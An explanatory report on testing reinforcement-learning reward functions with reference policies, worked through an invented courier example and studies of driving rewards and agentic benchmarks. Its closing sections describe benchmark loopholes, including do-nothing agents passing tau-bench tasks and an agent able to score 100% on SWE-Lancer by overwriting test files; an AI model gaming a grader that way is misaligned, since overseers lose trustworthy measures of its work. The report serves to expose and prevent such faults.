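# Checking a reward function with reference policies: random, greedy, conservative and oracle-like baselines

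## What the check does and the terms it needs

Checking a reward function with reference policies tests the goal of a machine-learning system before any learning starts. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and a learning algorithm changes the program to make higher scores more likely. People write reward functions and often get them wrong. To check one, a designer uses it to score a few behaviours whose quality is already known, some good and some plainly useless, and sees whether the good ones score highest.

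A mistake in the reward function matters because nothing later in the process corrects it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that even a perfect optimizer can do no better than the measure it optimizes. If the measure ranks a bad behaviour above a good one, a better learner will find the bad behaviour sooner. The study found flaws in nearly all the published driving rewards it examined.

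### Policies and returns

The environment is the world the program acts in, such as a video game, a simulated road or a computer with a task set up on it. At each step the program receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment changes, partly in response and partly on its own. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the key concepts of the field, notes that people often use "policy" and "agent" interchangeably, since the policy is in effect the agent's brain. A policy can be deterministic, with one fixed action for each situation, or it can choose actions at random with set probabilities. It does not have to be learned, and can be a three-line script, a trained neural network or a person holding a joystick.

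After each step the reward function issues a reward, a single number that can depend on the situation before the action, the action itself and the situation after it. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the total reward of one episode:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where T is the number of steps. Many systems discount, which means that they multiply each later reward by a further factor γ a little below 1, so that early rewards count for more. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, give a maze in which the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal and γ is 0.99. An agent that needs 17 steps there earns a return of about 0.84, and one that needs 15 earns about 0.86. Without the discount both would earn exactly 1, and the return would not distinguish the quick agent from the slow one.

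A policy's return can vary widely between episodes because the environment involves chance and the policy may too. The expected return of a policy π, written J(π), is the average return over all possible episodes, each weighted by its probability. Nobody can observe this average directly, but a designer can estimate it by running the policy many times and taking the mean of the returns. Knox and colleagues describe this estimate as practical and unbiased. Unbiased means that it is not systematically too high or too low, though it may be far off when there are few episodes.

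A reward function ranks every possible policy by its expected return, J. If J(A) is greater than J(B), policy A ranks above policy B, even if the designer would prefer B. The check tests this ranking on a few policies whose correct order the designer already knows.

### The courier

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a small invented environment, where a courier has one parcel to deliver each day. Each day is one episode. The courier can take a short road, take a long road or stay parked. The short road takes 2 minutes, but it is icy on 20% of days, and on those days the courier crashes after 1 minute and doesn't deliver the parcel. The long road takes 6 minutes and is always safe.

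The designer's first reward function gives +10 for a delivery, −1 for each minute of driving and −5 for a crash. That leaves four possible returns:

- short road, no ice: 10 − 2 = 8
- short road, ice: −1 − 5 = −6
- long road: 10 − 6 = 4
- parked: 0

Five policies are enough for a test. The greedy policy picks whatever looks best at the next step and ignores later consequences, so here it takes the short road every day. The conservative policy avoids risk even when this makes it slower or less successful, so it always takes the long road. The idle policy does nothing, so the courier stays parked. The random policy picks one of the three options with equal probability. The oracle-like policy uses information that a learner will not have, in this case whether there is ice that morning. It takes the short road on clear days and the long road on icy ones.

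The greedy courier earns 8 on four days out of five and −6 on the fifth, so its expected return is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−6) = 6.4 − 1.2 = 5.2. The oracle-like courier replaces the crash with a slow delivery, which raises the expected return to 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2. The random courier's expected return is the average of the three options, (5.2 + 4 + 0) / 3, or about 3.07.

| Policy | What it does | Days with a delivery | Days with a crash | Expected return |
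|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle-like | Short road if clear, long road if icy | 100% | 0% | 7.2 |
| Greedy | Always the short road | 80% | 20% | 5.2 |
| Conservative | Always the long road | 100% | 0% | 4 |
| Random | One of the three options, equal odds | 60% | about 7% | 3.07 |
| Idle | Stays parked | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The ranking looks right at the two ends, with the best-informed courier first and the one that never leaves last. In the middle, the reward ranks a courier that crashes one day in five above one that delivers every parcel unharmed. Some designers would accept that for the sake of speed, and others would call it a fault in the reward. Designers can't resolve this disagreement by arithmetic, so they have to decide what the order should be before computing anything.

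The greedy courier's return on any single day is either 8 or −6, never 5.2. A designer who tested it on just one icy morning would see it score lower than the courier that stayed parked.

### Four steps and no training

The policies in the table are reference policies, meaning that the designer knows beforehand how they behave and roughly how good they are. The designer uses them to test the reward and does not try to improve them. The check has four steps.

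1. State the expected order, that is, write down how the reference policies ought to rank before seeing any scores.
2. Choose the policies, so that between them they cover the mistakes the designer fears.
3. Run them in the environment, under the reward function in question, and average their returns.
4. Act on the result.

At the end of the check, the designer looks for an inversion, a pair of policies that the reward ranks opposite to the expected order. Suppose someone types +1 for a delivery instead of +10. The conservative courier now earns 1 − 6 = −5 every day and even the oracle-like courier averages −1.8, while the idle one still earns 0, so parking is the best thing a courier can do. The designer can find this mistake immediately by running five short scripts. Without them, the designer would train an agent, watch it sit still, and perhaps suspect the learning algorithm first.

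Practitioners' tutorials already follow this pattern, or most of it. Bhutani, in *OpenEnv*, a tutorial for a library of training environments, sets up the game Catch, in which a ball drops from a random column of a grid five columns wide and a paddle at the bottom earns +1 for catching it and 0 for a miss. The tutorial lists four policies with their expected success rates ahead of the run: about 20% for random moves, about 20% for a paddle that never moves, 100% for a script that moves towards the ball, and about 85% for a policy that learns as it goes. The first two figures are easy to confirm by hand. A paddle that ignores the ball ends up in some column, and the ball is equally likely to land in any of the five, so it catches one ball in five however it moves. A designer who measured 60% for the motionless paddle would know that something was broken, and would know it without having trained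 anything. (The learning policy in the list is not a reference policy in the sense used here, since its quality depends on how well the learning goes.)

Using fixed policies saves considerable training time. In the Atari experiments in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), a learning agent trained for 5,000 episodes in each trial and was then evaluated for 500 more without further learning. An episode could last up to 5 minutes, so training alone could take about 17 days of game time per trial, and the experimenters ran 30 trials for each method on each game. A fixed policy needs only the evaluation episodes. Experiments have grown since then, and Patterson and colleagues report that researchers now commonly benchmark agents on dozens of tasks, with the equivalent of 30 days of experience on each.

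Skipping the training also makes a bad result easier to interpret. When a trained agent behaves badly, the fault may lie in the reward, the learning algorithm, its settings, or a training run that stopped too early. Knox and colleagues observe, from experience and not from a survey, that designers commonly judge a reward function by the policies trained on it, which mixes these causes together. They argue for evaluating the reward independently of any learning algorithm. Reference policies are one way to do so, because a scripted policy involves no training.

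The check still takes some effort, because somebody has to write the good policy, and for a hard task that may be most of the work. Policies that do nothing or act at random take almost no effort to program, which partly explains why they appear so often.

### Two terms with other meanings

In recent literature, "reference policy" usually means something different from what it means in this report. It refers to a frozen model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is often the last stage of training a language model. In RLHF, the reward comes from a separate model trained on people's comparisons between answers, and the language model must stay close to the reference policy, also called the reference model, as it trains. The reference policy is usually a copy of the language model made just before reinforcement learning begins. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM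 Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as a frozen copy of either the fine-tuned model or the pretrained base model.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the reason for keeping such a copy: a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Training therefore maximizes

E[ r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, KL is a measure of how far the trained policy's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen model π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. The frozen model is thus part of the training objective. A reference policy in the sense of the check does its work before training and then leaves the scene, and its quality has to be known, which the KL penalty does not require. One model can fill both roles if the designer also runs it to see what it scores. Some recent training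 does without the frozen model's restraint: *VIMPO* (2026) notes that reducing or removing the penalty can improve reasoning in some settings.

"Baseline" is just as slippery. In benchmarking it means something to compare against, and the reference policies of the check are baselines in this sense. *Baselines*, a page of documentation for a simulated wildfire, lists four of them: a policy that does nothing, a random one, one that attacks the strongest fires and one that attacks the weakest. In policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely, a baseline is a number that the algorithm subtracts from the return, typically a prediction of what the policy would earn on average from that situation. The remainder estimates the advantage, which OpenAI defines as the value of an action minus the value of the situation:

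A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

For the random courier, V is 3.07, so the short road has an advantage of 5.2 − 3.07 = 2.13, the long road 0.93 and parking −3.07. Subtracting 3.07 shows which actions beat the courier's own average, but it doesn't test whether the reward is right. Confusingly, *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also calls the frozen model used in language-model training a "fixed baseline".

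### Where the practice comes from

Researchers first used simple policies as baselines for learning agents. Bellemare and colleagues, who turned Atari 2600 games into reinforcement-learning tasks with the change in game score as the reward, ran three such policies. Random picked a random action on every frame. Const repeated a single action for the whole episode, and Perturb took one fixed action 95% of the time and otherwise acted at random. For Const and Perturb, they reported the result from whichever action did best in each game. The learning agents beat these baselines in 40 of 55 games.

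The same results are more troubling when used to check the reward. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, the policy that did nothing scored best because it lost no points. In Seaquest, Perturb averaged 451 points and a human beginner averaged 156. The beginner played only five episodes, but a designer who expected a person to outscore a nearly constant push of the joystick would have needed to explain the difference.

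In a 2017 talk, the researcher John Schulman recommended starting any new problem by watching a random policy act, according to a listener's notes titled *DeepRLHacks*. Learning will probably succeed if random behaviour occasionally does the right thing, and probably fail if it never does. This tests whether a learner could find the reward, but a reward that is easy to find can still be wrong.

Tasks for language-model agents usually come with a verifier, a program or model that checks an attempt and assigns the reward. The corresponding controls are an empty run, which should fail, and a reference solution, which should pass. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used both controls in *Veritas* when deciding which benchmark verdicts to trust.

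## Writing down the expected order and testing the reward against it

The designer should write down the expected order before seeing any scores, because it is easy to rationalize an unexpected order afterwards. A designer who sees that the greedy courier scored 5.2 and the conservative one scored 4 may decide that speed mattered all along, and so miss an inversion.

Designers commonly adjust a reward to suit the results. In the study of driving rewards by Knox and colleagues, researchers described how they had designed the rewards in eight papers, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched it drive, changed the weights or terms of the reward, and trained again until they were satisfied. The resulting reward may suit only the algorithm and training time they used. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed by experiment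 that designers can overfit a reward function to a learning algorithm and its settings, and they found signs of the same problem when they observed experts designing rewards.

Booth and colleagues also found that experts typically judge how good each action is in each situation, while a learning algorithm maximizes the total reward. In the courier example, a penalty of 5 for a crash looks severe next to a penalty of 1 for a minute of driving. But the greedy courier crashes only one day in five, so it loses an average of 1 point a day to the crash penalty. It loses another 2 points a day in missed deliveries but gains 4.2 points by driving 4.2 fewer minutes than the conservative courier, which puts it 1.2 points ahead. An expected order compares whole policies, so it can expose a mistake that the designer would miss by looking at the rewards one at a time.

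The order should cover bad policies as well as good ones. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that finding the best policy is often impossible in a complex environment, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that a learner does find. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. Defining the task only as reaching the goal as quickly as possible doesn't settle whether walking into the fire is worse than standing at the start forever.

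### Rank the outcomes, not the names

A policy's name describes how it chooses, but its place in the order should depend on what happens when it runs. On a route that never ices over, the greedy courier delivers every parcel in 2 minutes, as the oracle-like one does, while the conservative courier wastes 4 minutes a day. Someone ranking by name could still place the greedy courier too low, because "greedy" sounds like a fault. It is safer to list each policy's outcomes, here its crashes, deliveries and minutes of driving, and then rank the lists with the names hidden.

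The reward should follow the same rule. Knox and colleagues point out that the standard textbooks on artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning advise designers to measure what they want achieved, not how they think the agent should achieve it. At least 13 of the 19 driving papers broke this rule, with rewards that encouraged the car to stay near the centre of its lane, to overtake, or to avoid changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give room to an unpredictable pedestrian. If the designer's order rests on the same idea, for instance that a car that keeps to its lane is the better driver, the order and the reward share a mistake that the check won't find.

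Thinking about outcomes can also expose a tie that should not be there. Suppose the reward is the share of the route that a car covers. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops exactly halfway with one that completes half its trips and never sets out on the rest. Both cover half the route on average, so they get the same average reward. Knox and colleagues say they would certainly choose the second for their own commutes.

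### Which pairs to include

Five policies make ten pairs, and the designer does not need to rank them all. A partial order is a ranking that leaves some pairs open. Abel and colleagues treat a partial order over policies as one way to define a task, in which the designer names some great policies, some good ones and some to avoid, and is indifferent about the rest. Drago, Mussi and Metelli also allow for pairs that nobody can compare, because these are common when people state preferences.

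The most useful pairs are those whose order nearly everyone agrees on. People find it hard to score behaviours consistently, as Knox and colleagues observe, but it is sometimes easy to say which of two is better. If the reward contradicts such a shared judgement, nobody can explain the disagreement as a matter of taste. For the courier, almost anyone would place the oracle-like policy first. Random and greedy are harder to order, because the random courier crashes a third as often as the greedy one but fails to deliver on 40% of days instead of 20%. A designer who can't decide may leave that pair out and test the other nine.

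In many tasks, each pair can consist of a successful run and a failed one. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) describes a system in which a language model writes the reward functions. The system calculates what recorded runs would earn under a new reward, and the reward counts as order-preserving if the successful runs earn more than the failed ones. Nobody has to rank the runs by hand, but the test does not check whether good successes earn more than poor ones.

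A small experiment suggests that comparing a reward with somebody's preferences helps designers. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, asked 11 practitioners to choose between reward functions for a small simulated task. When the practitioners could see a score for how well each reward agreed with an expert's ranking, they were 41% more successful at choosing rewards that produced good policies than when they saw only the reward functions.

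The later experiment, in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), was closer to ordinary design work. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. They all saw 15 pairs of video clips with an expert's choice marked in each pair, and after every change of weights they saw the reward each clip would get. Six of them also saw the agreement score. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs, against 20% for the other five. Both groups had the same pairs, so the experiment measures the benefit of seeing the score, not the benefit of the pairs themselves. With so few participants, the size of that benefit is uncertain.

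A short list of pairs does not normally prove that a reward is right. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) shows that asking a robot which of two trajectories it prefers can establish exactly whether its values match a person's. (A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one run.) But the proof assumes that the robot acts optimally under its own reward, that this reward is a weighted sum of features the person also uses, and that the person knows their own reward function. The last assumption does not fit a designer checking a reward, who would not need the check if they already had the correct function.

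### The courier's order and its four inversions

Suppose the courier's designer decides that crashes matter most, then deliveries, then time. The oracle-like, conservative and idle couriers never crash, so they take the top three places. Of these, the idle courier delivers nothing and comes third. The oracle-like courier drives for 2.8 minutes a day on average and the conservative one for 6, so the oracle-like courier comes first. The random courier crashes on about 7% of days and the greedy one on 20%, which puts greedy last:

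oracle-like > conservative > idle > random > greedy

The first reward ranked them oracle-like, greedy, conservative, random, idle. Six of the ten pairs agree with the expected order. The other four are inversions:

- greedy above conservative
- greedy above idle
- greedy above random
- random above idle

In each of them the reward favours the courier that crashes more often, so the crash penalty is the obvious suspect. Call the penalty c. The greedy courier's expected return is then

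0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−1 − c) = 6.2 − 0.2c

and the random courier's is

(6.2 − 0.2c + 4 + 0) / 3 = 3.4 − c/15

The other three couriers never crash, so changing c leaves their returns at 7.2, 4 and 0. Each inversion disappears once c passes a certain value:

- Conservative beats greedy when 4 > 6.2 − 0.2c, so c must be above 11.
- Random beats greedy when 3.4 − c/15 > 6.2 − 0.2c, so c must be above 21.
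- Idle beats greedy when 0 > 6.2 − 0.2c, so c must be above 31.
- Idle beats random when 0 > 3.4 − c/15, so c must be above 51.

Doubling the original penalty to 10 would therefore cure nothing, and raising it to 40 would still leave random above idle. That inversion needs the largest penalty because the random courier seldom crashes and earns something from its deliveries. A designer who had left the pair open could stop just above 31. With c at 100, all ten pairs come out as expected:

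| Policy, in the expected order | Days with a crash | Days with a delivery | Average minutes driven | Return at penalty 5 | Return at penalty 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle-like | 0% | 100% | 2.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Conservative | 0% | 100% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Idle | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | about 7% | 60% | 2.6 | 3.07 | −3.27 |
| Greedy | 20% | 80% | 1.8 | 5.2 | −13.8 |

### Published driving rewards, tested on one pair

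Knox and colleagues applied this kind of test to rewards from published work. They gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected driving venues. They then chose 10 for close study. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward, discount, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so the researchers wrote to the teams behind the other nine for the missing details.

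*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* compares two trajectories under reward functions from 10 published papers. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. The researchers assumed that any appropriate group of stakeholders would prefer staying parked to a certain collision. They estimated both returns by hand from the definition of each reward and some assumptions about speed and route length, so they didn't need a simulator. In one of the 10 papers a collision appeared to be impossible, which left nine rewards to test. Seven of the nine ranked the crash above staying parked.

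The calculations show how a car that crashes can outscore a parked one. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the other papers also used, gives 1 point for each metre of progress. A car that completes half of a one-kilometre route gets 500 points, and the penalty for total collision damage is 0.00002. After small adjustments for speed and for leaving the lane, the car that crashes scores 501 and the parked car scores 0. Another paper sets larger penalties, 100 for hitting a vehicle and about 1,000 for spending one second in the opposite lane, but the car collects 18,000 points for its speed before the crash and still finishes with 16,900. A third reward penalizes a car for standing still until time runs out, so the parked car scores about −3,711, while the one that crashes scores about 175.

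The exact returns depend on the assumptions, though the researchers expected that other reasonable choices would not change the overall findings. One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, and they caution against judging it by the safety standards of real roads. The other six, all from research on driving, fail on a pair whose correct order almost nobody would dispute, and anyone could have found the fault in each by calculating two returns.

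### How much risk the reward allows

The courier's first reward would pass the test that those seven failed. A day with a crash earns −6 and a day in the parking space earns 0, so the crash ranks lower, as it should. The greedy courier still outranks the idle one, because its good days more than offset its bad ones. Ranking outcomes that are certain doesn't determine how much risk of a bad outcome is acceptable.

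In a simple example from the 2025 paper by Muslimani and colleagues, a successful drive earns 10, a parked car earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that succeeds on 90% of drives and crashes on 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above the parked car. The reward puts the three individual outcomes in the right order, but many people would rather keep a car with that crash rate parked.

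Knox and colleagues measure the risk that a reward allows by finding its indifference point. This takes three outcomes: B is what happens if the agent doesn't gamble, C is a gamble that succeeds, and A is a gamble that fails. The indifference point is the probability of success, p, at which gambling earns exactly as much as not gambling:

G(B) = p G(C) + (1 − p) G(A)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A))

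In the example with returns of 10, 0 and −50, p is 50/60, or five in six. Driving ranks above parking if the car crashes on fewer than one drive in six. The designer can judge whether anyone would accept that crash rate much more easily than whether −50 is a large enough penalty.

The researchers worked out indifference points for the two driving rewards that had passed the earlier test. In the reward for crossing road junctions, a successful crossing earned 0.8, staying put −1 and a crash −10.1, so the indifference point was p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. Driving therefore ranked above staying put even for a car that crashed on 16% of its crossings. The route was about 20 metres long, so this amounts to one collision for every 0.11 km of driving. The other reward, for driving through crowds, had an indifference point of about 0.962, or one collision per kilometre.

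To judge these figures, the researchers compared them with the crash rates of American drivers. They took the rate of police-reported crashes for drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most often, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk teenager for driving to rank above parking. Even under the strictest reward, driving would still rank above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, but an error large enough to close that gap is very unlikely.

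For the courier, the gamble is the short road and the alternative is to stay parked. Let q be the share of days on which the short road is icy, and therefore the greedy courier's crash rate. Taking the short road earns exactly as much as parking when

0 = 8(1 − q) − (1 + c)q, so q = 8 / (9 + c)

With the original penalty of 5, q is 8/14, so the short road would beat parking unless the courier crashed on more than 57% of days. With a penalty of 100, it would still beat parking up to a crash rate of 8/109, or 7.3%. The repaired reward passes the order test on all ten pairs because the greedy courier crashes on 20% of days, well above that limit. If the road were icy only one day in twenty, the short road would score higher than parking under the same reward. The long road is a better alternative than parking because it earns 4, and it beats the short road at any crash rate above 4/109, or 3.7%.

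Suppose a designer would accept at most one crash in 10,000 trips and would otherwise keep the courier parked. Then 8 / (9 + c) must equal 1/10,000, so the penalty c must be 79,991. A designer is unlikely to choose that number by intuition and can't work it out from the expected order of the five couriers.

One objection to penalties this large is that an agent drives badly early in training, so it may correctly learn that it isn't yet safe enough to drive, settle on not moving, and never improve. Knox and colleagues take the objection seriously but think designers can get around it by starting training from a policy that already drives fairly well, or by starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The penalty a learner can cope with depends on its current skill, but the true reward is part of the task definition and shouldn't change as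 the learner improves. The designer should therefore check the reward with the final penalty in place, whatever the training schedule. The researchers left it to future work to show by experiment that agents can learn well in this way.

### Orders that no reward can produce

Sometimes no choice of reward values will produce the expected order. In the courier example, the random courier's expected return is the average of the greedy, conservative and idle returns, whatever the reward. An average can't be lower than all the numbers that go into it, so a designer who thinks random driving is the worst behaviour won't find a reward that ranks it below the other three.

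A rule of strict priority runs into a similar problem. "Crashes first, then deliveries, then time" worked for the five reference policies, but it can't work for every policy the courier might follow. Take a courier that uses the short road with probability 1/N each day and the long road otherwise. It crashes occasionally, so the rule places it below the idle courier, however large N is. Its expected return is

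(6.2 − 0.2c + 4(N − 1)) / N

which is below zero only if c is greater than 20N + 11. For N = 1 this is the greedy courier and the familiar threshold of 31. For N = 1,000 the penalty must exceed 20,011, and whatever penalty the designer picks, a larger N will defeat it. Skalse and Abate prove the general result. A single reward can reproduce a combination of several objectives over all policies only if the combination is a weighted sum of them, and strict priority is not a weighted sum except in trivial cases. This may not be a loss. The courier with N = 1,000 delivers almost every parcel and crashes about once in 5,000 days, and few designers would really prefer one that never leaves its parking space. The rule was probably stricter than what they meant.

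Other orders are impossible to produce with a Markov reward, the standard kind, because it depends only on the current step, not on earlier ones. Abel and colleagues prove that such orders exist in some environments. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No Markov reward ranks the four policies that do this above all the others.

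A smaller example of theirs shows why. There are two situations and two actions, left and right. The designer wants the agent to choose left in one situation and right in the other, but doesn't mind which way round. Suppose that both acceptable policies earn the highest possible return. Then left and right are both best actions in the first situation, because one policy chooses left there and the other chooses right. The same holds in the second situation. Every combination of actions is therefore optimal, including left in both and right in both, which the designer wanted to exclude. In the grid, the designer could avoid the problem by including the agent's previous move in the situation, so that the reward could penalize a change of direction.

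*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) counts the possible orders in a similar environment. We can picture it as two rooms, A and B. The agent starts in either room with equal probability, then chooses at each step which room to be in next. The discount factor is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies: always choose A, always choose B, stay in the current room, or switch rooms at every step. Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways without ties, but reward functions can produce only 12 of these rankings.

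The explanation lies in how often each policy does each thing. A policy's expected return is the sum, over every combination of room and choice, of the reward for that combination multiplied by the expected number of times it occurs, with later occurrences discounted. In this environment the discounted counts are:

| Policy | In A, choose A | In A, choose B | In B, choose A | In B, choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
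| Always A | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the first two rows gives the same numbers as one and a half times the third row plus half the fourth. The returns must obey the same equation, whatever the rewards are:

J(always A) + J(always B) = 1.5 J(stay) + 0.5 J(switch)

Suppose the designer wants both "always A" and "always B" to rank above both "stay" and "switch". The left side of the equation would then be larger than the right, so the equation could not hold. Ranking them both below "stay" and "switch" fails for the same reason. These two patterns account for eight of the 12 impossible orders, and the same equation rules out the other four.

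A designer can test for this by computer if the environment is small and fully known. Abel and colleagues show how to do it with linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. The program first calculates the discounted counts for the policies in question. Each statement that one policy should rank above another then becomes an inequality in which the rewards are the unknowns:

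(counts for the better policy − counts for the worse policy) · R ≥ ε

Here R is the list of unknown rewards and ε is the margin between the two policies. The program finds the R that makes ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, that R produces the order; otherwise no reward does. The four thresholds for the courier's crash penalty came from the same kind of calculation, with a single unknown. Abel and colleagues prove that the running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so the method is practical for problems much larger than toy examples, but it needs a finite environment whose workings the designer knows exactly.

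They also used the method on small random environments, most with four situations and three actions, to find out how common impossible tasks are. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, and in nearly all settings no Markov reward could express some of those sets. They also proved that an order can be possible in each of two environments even when no single reward can produce it in both, which matters to anyone who plans to reuse a reward across many levels or tasks.

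If the program finds that an order is impossible, changing the weights will not help. The designer can drop one of the pairs or add information to the situation, as with the previous move in the grid. The designer can also state the goal in another way, such as with temporal logic, which can express conditions on a whole run, or with methods that keep several objectives separate. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares what such alternatives can express with what Markov rewards can.

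## Random, idle and constant policies: what useless behaviour earns

A useless policy takes a few minutes to write and usually belongs near the bottom of the expected ranking. Its score is the task's floor, which is what an agent can earn without doing the work. The designer should be able to explain a high floor before training anything, though it isn't always a mistake.

The random policy shows how much reward an agent can get by chance, and the idle policy shows how much it can get by doing nothing. In the wildfire simulation that *Baselines* documents, for example, intense fires may burn out by themselves, so a run in which nobody fights them shows how much of the outcome depends on firefighting. A constant policy repeats one action or answer in every situation, which shows how much reward an agent can get while ignoring the situation.

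In the courier example, three of the five reference policies (greedy, conservative and idle) are constant, so the courier does the same thing every morning whether or not there is ice. Under the first reward, the oracle-like courier earns 7.2 and the best of these three earns 5.2, so knowing about the ice is worth 2 points a day. With a crash penalty of 100, it is worth 3.2. If the best constant policy matched the oracle-like one, the reward would give a learner no reason to check for ice.

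The random courier's expected return can't exceed that of the best constant courier, because it is the average of all the constant couriers' returns. The same holds for any task that consists of a single choice from fixed options, such as a multiple-choice question. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and B is the right answer to 40 of them. Guessing at random earns 25 marks on average, but always answering B earns 40. A designer who ran only the random policy would not notice the lopsided answer key. Trying only one constant could also miss it, so it is worth trying several, as Bellemare and colleagues did in each Atari game.

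### Random text and random tool calls

Calling a policy "random" doesn't fully specify it, even in the courier example. A courier that chooses evenly among the three options earns 3.07 on average. A courier that tosses one coin to decide whether to leave, and a second coin to choose a road, earns an average of 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 5.2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.3.

The problem is much larger for an agent built on a language model, which acts by writing text and calling tools such as a search function or a booking system. The simplest random policy picks tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, uniformly at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing a particular ten-token command is 1 in 10⁵⁰. The environment would reject nearly everything it wrote, so it would score about the same as an idle policy.

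Picking at random from valid tool calls is more revealing. A script chooses a tool, fills in arguments that exist in the environment, such as a real customer number, and sends the call. For questions, the script can submit the answer to a different question, as long as it is the right type, such as a number when the question asks for a number. A designer can also remove the task from the prompt and sample replies from the model about to be trained, which produces text similar to what the model will write early in training.

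Different random policies can score very differently on the same task. If success means leaving a database unchanged, a policy that outputs random tokens will pass, while one that makes random bookings will fail. A score for "random" therefore means little unless the designer records which version produced it.

### A do-nothing agent that beat GPT-4o

The best-known case of a high floor comes from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). An agentic benchmark is a set of multi-step tasks for an agent, with a program or model that grades the outcome. The researchers studied 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of faults, used what they learned to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and then assessed ten of the benchmarks against it.

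The checklist is based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in how they reported results.

One of the ten was tau-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and must follow the company's rules. The grader compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one, and for some tasks it also checks the agent's replies for certain text. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one.

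An agent that returns nothing also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. Repeating the runs would not have exposed the problem. Tau-bench also measures how often an agent solves a task in all k attempts, and the do-nothing agent behaves identically each time, so its airline score stays at 38% for any k. An agent whose success varies from run to run falls further behind as k grows.

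Another useless agent, which dumped all the data into its reply, scored even higher, passing 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. It changed nothing in the database, so it passed every task that the do-nothing agent passed. It also passed a few tasks in which the grader searched the reply for a piece of database text and ignored the rest. A designer who tested only the do-nothing agent would have underestimated the floor on the retail tasks by more than a third.

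WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, had a smaller version of the same fault. For some questions the correct response is to say that no answer exists, but the grading model also accepted an empty reply. An agent that did nothing passed 4.4% of the tasks.

On some tasks in KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast programs for graphics processors, a program can ignore its input and still give the correct output by returning a constant. The grader runs the agent's program and a correct one on the same random inputs and compares the outputs, but some of the functions barely depend on those inputs. One subtracts 2 from each input and replaces negative results with 0, so the output is always 0 if every input is below 2. Another takes the mean of a softmax, which turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, so the mean is always 1/n.

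Several items on the checklist address these faults. The right answer should be too complex for an agent to guess, and listing every possible answer should not count as success. Where the grader compares states, the required change should be complex enough that a trivial or random change is unlikely to produce it. Under the checklist, benchmark developers should also publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Of the ten benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues credited only GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with doing so, because it had reported the score of a search engine. That was generous, since a search engine does look up information.

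Useless policies cannot expose some faults in a reward function. On the software benchmark SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% by finding and overwriting the test files, which a random, idle or constant policy could not do.

### Empty submissions in 2026

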